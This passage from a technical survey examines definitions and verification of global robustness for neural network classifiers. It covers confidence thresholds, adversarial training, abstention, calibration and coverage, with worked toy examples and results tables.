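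Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, target the adversarial examples directly. Standard adversarial training asks for full confidence in the correct class throughout the ball around each training image. Their method, CCAT, asks for confidence to drop as the image moves away from the original. For a change of size d, the network should give the correct class the probability

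λ + (1 − λ)/n, with λ = (1 − d/ε)^10,

and divide the rest equally among the other classes. With ten classes, the target for the correct class is 0.41 after a change of only ε/10 and about 0.10 after a change of ε/2. During training, the attack looks for the change that gives a wrong class the most confidence, since only a confident mistake would get past a threshold.

This is in effect training for the symmetric property, because an altered image may get any class as long as its confidence is low.

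Stutz and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that it accepts 99% of the correctly classified, unaltered images, then measure the error rate on attacked images that pass it. All the networks below could reject inputs this way. "Seen" marks the type and size of change used in training.

| Dataset | Change | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | CCAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | L-infinity, 0.3 (seen) | 100% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
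| MNIST | L-infinity, 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 11.9% |
| SVHN | L-infinity, 0.03 (seen) | 99.9% | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| SVHN | L-infinity, 0.06 | 100% | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| SVHN | L2, 2 | 100% | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.03 (seen) | 100% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.06 | 100% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 2 | 100% | 98.4% | 52.2% |

CCAT's main advantage over standard adversarial training is against changes that neither was trained on. On MNIST, standard adversarial training fails completely when the tolerance grows from 0.3 to 0.4, while CCAT's error rises only to 11.9%. But on CIFAR-10, CCAT misclassifies more than two thirds of the attacked images that pass the threshold, even at the tolerance used in training. Other adversarially trained networks in the same comparison, some much larger, had error rates of about 45%.

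The true error rates could be higher still, because attacks can find mistakes but can't prove there are none. On SVHN, the best single attack run produced an error rate of 23.6% against CCAT, while all 84 runs together produced 39.1%. The gap was smaller for standard adversarial training, where the best single run produced 52.1% and all runs together produced 56.0%. Lowering confidence seems to make confident mistakes harder to find as well as rarer, so a weak attack can make a network trained this way look much safer than it is.

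Similar problems appear in other kinds of model. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports attempts to train a confidence score that is informative both on unaltered images and under attack, for models that answer questions about images. No amount of adversarial training achieved both in any of the twelve settings tested. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) studies a classifier that compares each input with stored categories and uses the quality of the match much like a confidence score. After adversarial training, a better match no longer reliably meant a more accurate answer, so a rejection threshold chosen before such training needs to be rechecked afterwards.

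Some researchers now look for signals other than confidence. *Learning to Verify* (2026) argues for combining several aspects of a model's behaviour when deciding whether to reject an input. Kalita and Singh tested one such signal, the stability of the answer under their six mild changes. It separated unaltered from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83 at 2/255, where confidence did worse than chance. An attacker who knows about this check can defeat it by seeking changes that also keep the answer stable, which lowered the AUROC to 0.09 at 4/255. But this attack changed the class of only 6% of the images, compared with 98% for the attack that ignored the check. Kalita and Singh didn't test stronger attacks of this kind, and they don't claim that the check makes a network robust.

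## What does the guarantee buy in practice, and when is it empty?

Suppose a system acts on the classifier's answer when confidence exceeds κ and passes every other input to a person. An attacker may have changed the input by up to ε before it arrived, so the system sees the altered input x′ and never the original x. A proof of either property then guarantees the following:

| Original x | Received x′ | Asymmetric property | Symmetric property |
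| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| would be accepted | accepted | same class as x | same class as x |
| would be rejected | accepted | same class as x | any class |
| accepted or rejected | rejected | a person decides | a person decides |

The asymmetric property guarantees that every answer the system acts on is the class the network would have given the original input. The symmetric property guarantees this only if the system would also have accepted the original input. Otherwise, a small change can turn an unsure "cat" into a confident "dog" that the system acts on, as in the earlier example.

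The asymmetric property rules this out, but it doesn't protect the decision to ask a person. At κ = 0.75 and ε = 0.1, where the toy lamp classifier has both properties, an attacker can change (0.7, 0.3) into (0.8, 0.2). Both images are "left", but the confidence rises from 0.731 to 0.832, which is above κ, so nobody checks the image. If the left pixel is bright only because of glare, a person might have noticed.

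### Forced rejections

Neither property stops an attacker from turning an accepted input into a rejected one. On a connected domain, any system that accepts some inputs and rejects others must have an accepted input within ε of a rejected one, because the system is then a two-class classifier, with "accept" and "reject" as the classes, and the chain proof applies to it.

The number of exposed inputs depends on how fast confidence falls. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) examined CCAT, which trains confidence to drop as an image moves away from the original. On MNIST, CCAT rejected only 1.82% of unaltered test images. But for 99.30% of the test images, some change of at most 0.02, about five of the 255 brightness steps, led to a rejection.

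Rejections can be disruptive. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign, a person may have to take over. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues object that earlier studies of robustness with rejection don't penalize a classifier for rejecting altered inputs. They use a penalty that is highest for unaltered inputs and never rises as the change grows, such as (1 − r/ε)^t, where r is the size of the change and ε is the largest change allowed. On CIFAR-10, their training method lowered the combined loss from mistakes and rejections by at least 7.3% compared with existing methods.

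They also prove how much rejection can help when rejecting an altered input doesn't count as a mistake. If any two-class classifier is modified to reject everything within ε/2 of its decision boundary, an attacker who can change inputs by ε does no more damage to it than one who can change them by ε/2 does to the original classifier, even if rejecting an unaltered input counts as a mistake. This is because an attacker who starts from an accepted input has to cross the rejected strip on both sides of the boundary. The same factor of two separates the symmetric property from the asymmetric one in the linear case.

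A verifier could address forced rejections by also checking that inputs with confidence above a second, higher threshold stay above κ after any change of up to ε. In the toy example with κ = 0.75 and ε = 0.1, a second threshold of 0.86 is enough. Images with confidence between 0.75 and 0.86 may still be vulnerable to forced rejection.

### One proof instead of one per input

The asymmetric property amounts to a local certificate of radius ε for every input the system accepts. When an input arrives, the system therefore only has to compare its confidence with κ, rather than run a local verifier, which can take many minutes per input on a large network.

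This matters most for networks that run under tight limits on time, memory or power. Athavale and colleagues chose two of their 2026 test cases partly for this reason. The LHC network is designed for specialised chips that classify particles in real time, and the HAR network is meant for wearable devices with little memory and power. TwoSafe's asymmetric proof for HAR at ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.99 ran once, before any deployment, and took 2.5 seconds on a server.

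The symmetric property doesn't provide a local certificate, because an accepted input may have a close neighbour in another class.

A single threshold also rejects some inputs that a separate check would certify. The toy classifier gives the image (0.5, 0) a confidence of 0.665, so a system with κ = 0.75 rejects it. But no change smaller than 0.25 alters its class, so a local verifier would certify it at ε = 0.157, the largest tolerance for which the property holds at κ = 0.75. A system with time to spare could therefore accept confident inputs at once and run a local verifier on the others before calling a person.

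### Guarantees that cover nothing

A network whose confidence never exceeds κ has both properties for every ε. On the box [0,1]^2, the toy classifier's confidence never exceeds 0.936, so at κ = 0.95 it counts as robust to changes of any size, including one that switches the left lamp off and the right lamp on. At that threshold, however, the system would send every image to a person.

Researchers who study abstention measure two kinds of error so that a classifier can't score well just by abstaining. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) counts an abstention as a mistake on an unaltered input but not on an altered one, so a classifier that always abstains has 0% adversarial error and 100% natural error. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) uses similar measures and proves that, with the decision boundaries fixed, enlarging the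 abstention region lowers adversarial error and raises natural error. A proof of a confidence-restricted property covers only the adversarial side of this tradeoff.

A guarantee can also be empty for only some classes. In the toy example, the confidence for "dark" never exceeds 0.576, so at κ = 0.75 the system refers every dark image to a person. If only one class ever exceeds κ, the symmetric property holds for every ε, because no two confident inputs can have different classes.

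In their June 2026 paper, Athavale and colleagues acknowledge the risk of vacuous guarantees. TwoSafe does a light check for confident inputs by looking at the centres of the zonotopes it propagates, but it doesn't search for them beyond that. The check found a confident input for every network except ACAS Xu.

For ACAS Xu, the failure to find a confident input is probably not just bad luck. The symmetric proofs needed thousands of splits, and each split produces zonotopes with new centres. If the check covered all of those centres, it tested a great many inputs and none was confident.

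Using softmax here creates a further problem. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), an ACAS Xu network computes five scores, and the aircraft receives the advisory with the lowest. But Athavale and colleagues define the class as the output with the highest score, and they don't mention reversing the signs. If they didn't reverse them, their confidence measures how far the worst advisory stands out from the others, and the proof is about which advisory is worst rather than which one the aircraft receives.

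The HAR check leaves a smaller gap. TwoSafe proved all its HAR results without splitting, so each proof involved a single centre, which can belong to only one class. But the symmetric guarantee is empty if only one class has confident inputs. For κ = 0.6, the counterexample at ε = 0.01 consists of two inputs with different classes and confidences above 0.6, so the proof at ε = 0.001 and the same κ covers at least two classes. The paper gives no such evidence for κ = 0.9 or 0.99.

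Checking for confident inputs is much easier than proving robustness, because it needs only one copy of the network. Running a dataset through the network may produce a confident input for each class. If it doesn't, a solver can bound the largest margin of each class, as VHAGaR does. If that margin is below ln(κ/(1 − κ)), no input of that class is confident.

### Why κ means different things in different networks

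Dividing all logits by a positive number T, called the temperature, leaves every prediction unchanged, as in the earlier pixel-sum example, but it changes confidence. With two classes and a margin of M, confidence becomes 1/(1 + e^(−M/T)), so a confidence above 0.9 requires

M > T·ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2T.

Anyone can make this change by dividing the last layer's weights and constants by T. The last column of the table gives the threshold at which the rescaled network has the same guarantee as the original at κ = 0.9.

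| T | Margin needed for κ = 0.9 | Threshold with the original guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.988 |
| 1 | 2.20 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4.39 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 8.79 | 0.634 |

"Robust above 0.634" sounds much better than "robust above 0.988", but the two can describe the same decisions on the same inputs.

Keeping κ fixed while raising T is worse, because it can make the guarantee vacuous. At κ = 0.75, the toy classifier has the asymmetric property up to ε = 0.157. If we divide its logits by 2, its highest confidence on the box falls to 0.736. No input in the box then reaches κ, so the property holds for every ε.

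Even an extreme confidence threshold is hard to interpret without knowing how large the network's margins are. *Revisiting Differential Verification* mentions three networks for which two tools could prove agreement with a reference network only at a confidence of 1 − 10^(−7), and calls this an extremely limited guarantee. That threshold requires a margin of about 16, so the guarantee would cover almost no inputs in a network whose margins seldom pass 5. But the largest margin on VHAGaR's 550-neuron MNIST network averages 38.6, so a guarantee at the same threshold could still cover many inputs there.

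The number of classes also matters, because a two-class network's confidence never falls below 50%, even for an image that fits neither class, while confidence in a network with thousands of classes can fall far lower. *LiNiO2/NiO Phase Prediction Using Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) therefore rescales confidence so that its lowest possible value is 0 in every network.

With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change which of two inputs gets the higher confidence (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*). The toy classifier gives the image (1, 0.75) a confidence of 0.705 and the image (0.625, 0.25) 0.691. At T = 0.5 these become 0.879 and 0.909, so the order reverses. The second image has the larger margin, 1.5 compared with 1, and as T approaches 0 the ranking by confidence approaches the ranking by margin.

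### Does calibration solve the problem?

Athavale and colleagues (2024) responded to the worry about vacuous guarantees by arguing that an accurate network with low confidence is miscalibrated. A network is calibrated if, among the inputs to which it gives confidence t, it classifies a share t correctly.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N test inputs into bins by confidence, and compares the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there:

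ECE = Σ_b (N_b/N)·|accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where N_b is the number of inputs in bin b. For example, suppose 800 of 1,000 inputs have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.93, while the other 200 have an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.036. The maximum calibration error, which Athavale and colleagues also mention, is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.10. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) prefers an adaptive version of the ECE, which chooses the bins so that each holds the same number of inputs.

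The reply is right for sufficiently accurate networks. If a network is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy a. Inputs above κ have a confidence of at most 1 and the rest have at most κ, so the share of inputs above κ must be at least

(a − κ)/(1 − κ).

The 2024 Law School network has 0.94 accuracy. If it were calibrated, at least 85% of the data would have confidence above 0.6, and at least 40% above 0.9. For the German Credit network, which has 0.71 accuracy and a proof at κ = 0.75, the formula gives a negative lower bound, so it doesn't guarantee that any data lies above the threshold.

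Calibrating a network can also make a guarantee weaker. The standard method, temperature scaling, chooses the temperature T that best matches confidence to accuracy on labelled data. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* notes that networks are often overconfident. Correcting overconfidence requires T above 1, which lowers confidence, so the property at a given κ covers fewer inputs and is easier to satisfy.

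Some networks need the opposite correction, a temperature below 1. *LiNiO2/NiO Phase Prediction Using Artificial Neural Networks* reports best temperatures of 0.41 and 0.35 for its two networks, which recognise orientations of lithium nickel oxide and nickel oxide. Calibration therefore lowers the margin that a confidence of 0.9 implies from 2.20 to 0.90 for the first network and 0.77 for the second. A proof at κ = 0.9 for the uncalibrated networks would not carry over to the calibrated ones, so a verifier has to check each network with the temperature that people will use.

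Calibration also describes a network's behavior only on a particular data distribution, while the property covers the whole input space. A network can be perfectly calibrated on photographs and still assign 99% confidence to static, or to a photograph that an attacker has altered. The ECE would not measure this, since none of those inputs are in the test set.

Finally, a useless network can be perfectly calibrated. On the Law School data, a network that always answers "pass" with confidence 0.95 has about 95% accuracy and an ECE of about 0. At κ = 0.9 it accepts every input and is robust for every ε. The problem is visible only when the results are broken down by class.

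### Coverage, the missing number

Coverage is the share of inputs, under a stated distribution, whose confidence exceeds the threshold κ. Athavale and colleagues observe that a higher threshold generally makes TwoSafe faster, because it has to prove robustness for a smaller part of the input space. A higher threshold also lowers coverage, so the guarantee applies to fewer of the user's inputs.

This table shows the trade-off for the toy classifier. The tolerances are exact values for the box [0,1]^2, rounded down. The first coverage column is for images drawn uniformly from the box. The second is for realistic images of a lit lamp, with one pixel drawn uniformly from 0.8 to 1 and the other from 0 to 0.2.

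| κ | ε, asymmetric | ε, symmetric | Accepted, uniform images | Accepted, lit lamps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.060 | 0.120 | 59% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 0.157 | 0.315 | 32% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.348 | 0.697 | 4% | 45% |
| 0.95 | any | any | 0% | 0% |

Raising κ from 0.6 to 0.75 more than doubles the tolerance without rejecting any realistic image of a lit lamp. Raising it to 0.9 doubles the tolerance again, but a person then has to look at more than half of these images. Judging by the uniform column, even the first increase would appear to reject many inputs, so coverage is useful only if it is measured on a distribution that resembles the inputs the system will receive. The system rejects every dark image at all four thresholds.

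Coverage is a standard measure in research on selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer, and its companion is selective risk, the error rate among accepted inputs. If the system accepts nothing, *ShiftGuard* (2026) leaves selective risk undefined rather than setting it to zero. Rabanser and Papernot set the accuracy on accepted inputs to 0 in this case. A verifier instead returns "safe", because a statement about all confident inputs is true when there are none.

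Confidence thresholds tend to keep the right answers. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a 2017 result by Geifman and El-Yaniv, who used a softmax threshold on ImageNet. At 60% coverage, the correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses for only 2% of accepted images. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) measured cost-weighted error on five datasets and found that it generally fell on all five as coverage fell.

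This evidence concerns ordinary inputs, and it weakens when the inputs change. Rabanser and Papernot tested CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted images and a cancer detector on data from a different hospital system. The further the test data moved from the training data, the further accuracy on accepted inputs fell below the best achievable at the same coverage. They describe the classifiers as becoming "over-confidently wrong". A robustness proof covers the whole box, so it still holds wherever the inputs come from, but the coverage and accuracy reported with it have to be measured again on the new data.

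Rabanser and Papernot also tested which methods make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For three types of network on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling clearly improved the ECE but barely changed the trade-off between accuracy and coverage. Averaging five separately trained networks gave the largest improvement. It would also make a global proof much harder, because comparing two runs of the combined classifier involves ten networks, and each confidence is an average of five softmax outputs.

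Coverage also determines how much the symmetric property protects. Let c be the coverage, r the selective risk and e the error rate of the network on all inputs, accepted or not. Suppose an attacker can change any input by up to ε without changing its correct class. The share of inputs that the attacker can turn into an accepted mistake is then at most

- e under the asymmetric property, because an accepted answer always matches the class of the original input
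- cr + (1 − c) under the symmetric property, because a rejected original can become an accepted input of any class.

With 90% coverage, a selective risk of 1% and an overall error rate of 5%, these limits are 5% and 10.9%. If a higher κ lowers coverage to 50%, the first limit stays at 5%, but the second rises to at least 50%. The symmetric property therefore guarantees little when the network is rarely confident on real data, even if the proof is sound.

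Some methods treat coverage as a requirement from the start. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) fixes a coverage and a risk, then searches for two thresholds that meet them. One threshold determines which inputs to accept, and the other determines how many candidate classes to return for each. A user of a confidence-restricted proof could similarly start by choosing the lowest acceptable coverage, then find the highest κ that achieves it on real data, and then use a verifier to find the largest ε at that κ.

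### What a report of a proof should state

Someone deciding whether to rely on such a proof needs to know:

- whether it covers the asymmetric or the symmetric property
- the tolerance ε, with the norm and the scale of each feature
- the threshold κ, with the temperature and the number of classes, and preferably the margin that the verifier used
- the domain over which the proof holds
- the coverage on a named dataset, in total and for each class, along with the error rate among accepted inputs
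- a confident input for each class, preferably a real one, or a statement that the class has none.

Athavale and colleagues report most of the first four items for HAR, but not how many real sensor recordings have a confidence above κ, or whether all six activities ever reach it. Running the public HAR dataset through the network once would answer the first question and might answer the second.

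## What other definitions avoid the collapse, and what do they cost?

A confidence threshold avoids the collapse by exempting some steps in the chain proof. Other definitions let the classifier abstain, limit how much its outputs can change, compare only inputs in different categories, or tolerate rare violations.

### Abstention built into the network

In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson give the network an extra output ⊥, which means that it declines to answer. Their definition of global robustness is

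for all x and x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ class(x) = class(x′) or class(x) = ⊥ or class(x′) = ⊥.

This is the symmetric confidence-restricted property with "gets an answer" in place of "has confidence above κ". The way the network decides when to abstain is new.

Let K_ij be a number such that moving the input by some distance changes z_j − z_i by at most K_ij times that distance. When class j has the highest logit, the network computes one more logit for a chosen radius r:

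z_⊥ = max_{i≠j} (z_i + K_ij·r).

It answers j if z_j is above z_⊥, and ⊥ otherwise. (This is the tighter of two versions in the paper. The other bounds each logit separately and uses K_i + K_j.)

Every answer is a local certificate of radius r, as in the earlier Lipschitz argument. At the answered input, z_j − z_i is more than K_ij·r, so changing the input by up to r cannot reduce the difference to 0.

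Global robustness follows if r = ε/2. When two answered inputs are at most ε apart, their midpoint is within ε/2 of both, so all three have the same class.

For the toy lamp classifier under L-infinity, K is 8 between "left" and "right", and 4 between either of them and "dark". The image (0.75, 0.5) has logits of 3 for "left", 2 for "right" and 1 for "dark". At ε = 0.1, the radius is 0.05 and z_⊥ is 2 + 8 × 0.05 = 2.4, which is below 3, so the answer is "left". At ε = 0.3, the radius is 0.15 and z_⊥ is 3.2, which is above 3, so the answer is ⊥.

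If no K_ij exceeds L, the network answers whenever the margin is above Lε/2, which is the earlier condition Lε ≤ 2t solved for t. The threshold is computed from the chosen ε and the network's constants, whereas in a confidence-restricted proof someone chooses κ and a verifier checks whether it is high enough for ε. Changing the temperature has no effect, because dividing all the logits by T also divides every K_ij by T.

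Abstaining in this way can also reject fewer inputs than a softmax threshold. The table compares the two on the toy classifier, at the tolerances for which the symmetric property holds. The uniform images and lit lamps are the same as in the earlier coverage table.

| ε | κ for this ε | Uniform images accepted, κ | Uniform images accepted, ⊥ | Lit lamps accepted, κ | Lit lamps accepted, ⊥ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
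| 0.120 | 0.6 | 59% | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.315 | 0.75 | 32% | 47% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.697 | 0.9 | 4% | 9% | 45% | 88% |

The same softmax threshold applies to every input, so it has to be high enough for the region where confidence rises fastest. It rejects every dark image at all three values of κ. The ⊥ version accepts all realistic dark images at the two smaller tolerances, because it compares "dark" with each lamp separately.

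### What abstention costs

The outputs of ordinary networks change too quickly with their inputs for this method to work. Leino and colleagues bound K by multiplying, across layers, the largest factor by which each layer can increase the L2 length of a change in its input. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* reports a bound of 12 million for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. At a radius of 0.141, the network would then need a margin of more than a million logits to give an answer. A tighter bound wouldn't solve the problem, because the true constant is at least 1,100.

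The network therefore has to learn to be less steep. Leino and colleagues treat ⊥ as an extra class that is never the right answer and then train as usual, so the network loses points whenever it cannot certify a training image. This brought the CIFAR-10 bound down to 15.8. These were the results in 2021, for L2 changes:

| Dataset and radius | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, new training, ignoring ⊥ | Correct and certified | Correct under attack |
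| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 62.8% | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 85.7% | 77.0% | 58.4% | 69.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 0.141 | 35.9% | 35.5% | 22.4% | 32.3% |

The last two columns show results for the new training, and the true share of correct and robust images lies between them. The ordinary networks had no certified images. On CIFAR-10, the new training lowers accuracy by about nine percentage points and gives a certified correct answer on 58% of images.

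In return, certification is fast. The network certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, while randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each image and takes a vote, needed more than ten hours. Randomised smoothing certified more images (64.2%), but each of its certificates has a small chance of being wrong.

Leino and colleagues prove that, in principle, using one constant for the whole input space need not reduce the robustness that can be certified on a finite set of points, even though a network may be steep in only a few places. Suppose a two-class network is robust to radius r at each point of the set. By the midpoint argument, points of different classes are more than 2r apart. Define a new classifier that gives each input the class of its nearest point in the set. Let its score be the distance to its decision boundary divided by r, positive on one side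 and negative on the other. The score changes by at most 1/r per unit of distance, and every point in the set is more than r from the boundary, so the single constant 1/r is enough to certify them all.

That classifier has only memorised the points. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training can find a network that does equally well on new images, as Leino and colleagues acknowledge. They also found their method of bounding K too loose for L-infinity.

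The definition also has the weaknesses of the symmetric property. A network that always outputs ⊥ satisfies it, and an attacker can still make a network abstain on an input it would otherwise classify.

### Limits on how far the outputs move

Another definition, mentioned at the start, drops classes altogether. On a box-shaped domain, it requires of an output z_j that

for all x and x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ |z_j(x) − z_j(x′)| ≤ δ.

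Boetius and Leue trace this version to a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues. Non-constant networks can satisfy it because the output can change slightly at each step along a chain and these changes add up, whereas requiring the "same class" allows no change at any step. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.4, the toy classifier's "left" logit can fall from 4 to 0 in the ten steps from (1, 0) to (0, 1), by 0.4 per step. Any network with a Lipschitz constant satisfies the definition for a large enough δ.

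It makes most sense when the output is a quantity. Fukuda and colleagues give the example of adaptive cruise control, where similar traffic situations should lead to similar control actions. Such a system has no decision boundary, so it needs no exemption.

A classifier's predicted class can still change near a boundary, as the toy example showed. But if the definition holds for every logit, an input with a margin above 2δ keeps its class, which gives the asymmetric property. Margins above δ are enough for the symmetric property. With δ = 0.5, the softmax threshold is 0.731 for the asymmetric property and 0.622 for the symmetric one.

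Like κ, δ means little by itself, because dividing all the logits by ten makes it ten times smaller without changing a single class.

According to Boetius and Leue, verifiers could not handle this property in 2017. Fukuda and colleagues' 2026 program, SABRE, now settles some cases. It starts with RaVeN, an existing tool that bounds the difference between two runs at every neuron. If the bounds are too loose, SABRE splits the problem by which run has the higher value at a neuron, and keeps splitting until it has an answer or runs out of time.

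| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | Settled by RaVeN | Settled by splitting | Not settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 121 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 71 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 106 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 125 |
| German road signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 75 |

SABRE and RaVeN settled 319 of 817 problems in total, with time limits between seven minutes and two hours. Splitting on differences settled 204 problems that RaVeN could not, while the better of two methods that split on single neurons settled 98. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where the single-neuron methods did better overall, mostly because of the problems with the smallest ε.

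For MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the road signs, the domain is a box around one image rather than the whole pixel box. The images in that box differ from the central one by at most 12/256 in each pixel, and ε is at most 3/256. The properties checked concern pairs of inputs, but they cover little more than an ordinary local certificate does, so the neuron counts overstate the advance on TwoSafe's 500 ReLUs. Only the ACAS Xu problems use the operating ranges of the original benchmark.

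Boetius and Leue propose a way to check such definitions without a dedicated tool. They put one small network in front of two copies of the classifier and another behind them. The front network takes an input and a change, adds them, clips the result to the box, and passes the original input and the clipped result to the two copies. The rear network compares the copies' outputs and returns a number that is negative exactly when the pair of inputs violates the property. A verifier for single runs can then check the combined network. The same approach works for the definition with ⊥. They report no experiments, so it is unknown how large a classifier this could handle.

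### Comparisons across categories only

CertiFair and a similar verifier, Fairify, split the input space by its categorical features, such as gender or employment status. Boetius and Leue state a simple property called dependency fairness, which requires inputs that differ only in a sensitive attribute to get the same class.

A classifier has this property exactly when its answer never depends on the attribute. The answer can still depend on income in any way.

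This definition has an advantage over a confidence threshold because it gives applicants the same protection whether the model is certain or unsure about them.

However, the property doesn't restrict the effect of small changes in the numeric features. A credit model that approves everyone with an income of at least 30,000 satisfies it, even though a woman with 29,999 and a man with 30,000 get different answers. The property allows this because their incomes differ. Extending it to pairs whose incomes differ slightly would bring the collapse back, as shown earlier.

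Boetius and Leue themselves call dependency fairness overly simplistic. A developer can satisfy it by withholding the protected attribute from the network, but this doesn't guarantee fair treatment because other features, such as a postcode, may carry much of the same information.

### Likely inputs in place of all inputs

Most of the pixel box is static, so another option is to require robustness only on images that could really occur. An image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture, could do this if it served as the front network in Boetius and Leue's construction. They instead build their front networks by hand, and the pairs cover the whole box.

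Requiring robustness only at pictures produced by a generator would not by itself remove the collapse. If the generator accepts every point in a box as input and its output varies continuously with the input, then small steps connect any two of its pictures, and a classifier that is robust at all of them must give them the same class. Avoiding this requires a generator that leaves gaps between the classes or a definition that allows some violations.

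*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) does both. It draws inputs from a probabilistic program, a model that takes a class label and builds an example of that class through a series of random choices. Ideally, the program's outputs stay well away from the true boundaries between classes. The definition then applies to a random input from the program instead of every input.

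They also relax the condition on each input. An input passes if at most a share t of the changes within radius r alter its class. The curve R(t) gives the share of generated inputs that pass at each threshold t.

Estimating it is difficult when t is tiny, since someone who tries 100,000 random changes will probably never see an event with a probability of 10^(−10). Li and colleagues proceed in three steps:

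1. For each generated input, they try a few hundred random changes and record the mean and spread of the margin. If the margins follow a normal distribution, these two numbers give the probability that the class changes.
2. For a few dozen of the inputs, they estimate this probability more carefully. They repeatedly keep the changes that come closest to altering the class and search onwards from there.
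3. They fit a straight line between the two estimates on a logarithmic scale and use it to correct the rest.

In a test of one network that reads handwritten characters from 50 classes, about 95% of 800 generated characters passed at t = 10^(−5), 86% at 10^(−10) and 74% at 10^(−15).

An attacker needs only one change that works and doesn't choose changes at random. A character that fails at t = 10^(−15) is not robust in the usual sense, so by these estimates at most 74% of the characters are robust. The curve gives no lower limit on that share.

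The result also depends on the program producing the inputs that the network will receive. Li and colleagues rely on experts to build the structure of a task into the program. They had a good program for handwritten characters, but writing one for street scenes or medical images may be harder than building the classifier.

(Li and colleagues also list a definition that a perfect classifier would always pass: every altered input must get the class that is correct for the altered input itself. Checking it would take a correct label for every point in the ball.)

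### A score from a hundred images

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) goes further towards testing. It starts from the output-difference definition and replaces "every pair" with a random pair. For each class, it takes sample images, estimates for each one the probability that a random change of at most ε moves the network's score for that class by less than δ, and averages these probabilities to get the class's robustness score. The method needs no access to the network's weights and took under 21 minutes per class on a CIFAR-10 network with about 800,000 parameters.

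With ε = 0.04, δ = 0.07 and 100 images per class, all ten scores were between 99.52% and 99.91%. These scores measure resistance to random changes, and a network can score near 100% yet have almost no resistance to an attacker. In the experiments of Kalita and Singh described earlier, an attack with a smaller tolerance of 8/255 ≈ 0.031 changed the predicted class of every image on four other CIFAR-10 networks. Nobody has reported both the random-change score and the attack result for the same network.

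The statistical guarantee is also weaker than it looks. Levy and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of n independent values is likely to be from the true mean. It requires a range that certainly contains every value. They take the range from the spread of the scores they observed. The only range known in advance is 0 to 1, and with 100 images and an error of 5 percentage points the inequality then gives

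2e^(−2 × 100 × 0.05²) ≈ 1.2

as the limit on the probability of a larger error, which is no limit at all. About 1,430 images per class would bring it down to 0.16%, the highest value that Levy and colleagues report for any class.

Even if we accept their calculation, the best and worst classes are only 0.39 points apart, far less than the 5-point tolerance. The best class was "airplane", for which they concentrated on pictures of one model, the Airbus A320-200. So the experiment doesn't establish that some classes are more robust than others, although they may well be.

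Blohm and colleagues' sampling guarantee is more informative about attacks because it uses the distance to the nearest input of another class.

### Robustness around test points

Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, stay closer to ordinary local robustness. They object that a robustness score depends on the particular test inputs collected. They moved each test input slightly at random 100 times and measured robustness each time. For one diabetes classifier trained to resist attacks, the share of correct and robust inputs ranged from 67% to 73%.

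Under one alternative definition, a classifier is resilient at a test input x if it is correct at x and no attack changes its answer at x or at any neighbour of x. The neighbours are the inputs that the tester might have collected instead of x.

When the neighbours form a box around x, as in the paper's experiments, resilience amounts to local robustness against a larger change. Small steps inside the box connect all the neighbours, so they must all have the same class as x. The classifier must therefore assign that class to every input an attacker could reach from anywhere in the box. The collapse does not arise because resilience is required only around test inputs, which are finite in number.

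What makes the work relevant to global robustness is the method. For decision trees, Calzavara and colleagues compute where in the whole input space an attack could change the answer, without using any data. Their example has two features:

- If x_1 ≤ 10, the tree answers +1 when x_2 ≤ 5 and −1 otherwise.
- If x_1 > 10, it answers +1 when x_2 ≤ 8 and −1 otherwise.

Suppose an attacker can change one feature by up to 1. The analysis follows both the original and the altered input down the tree and finds three regions where they can end at different answers:

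- x_1 ≤ 10 and 4 < x_2 ≤ 6
- x_1 > 10 and 7 < x_2 ≤ 9
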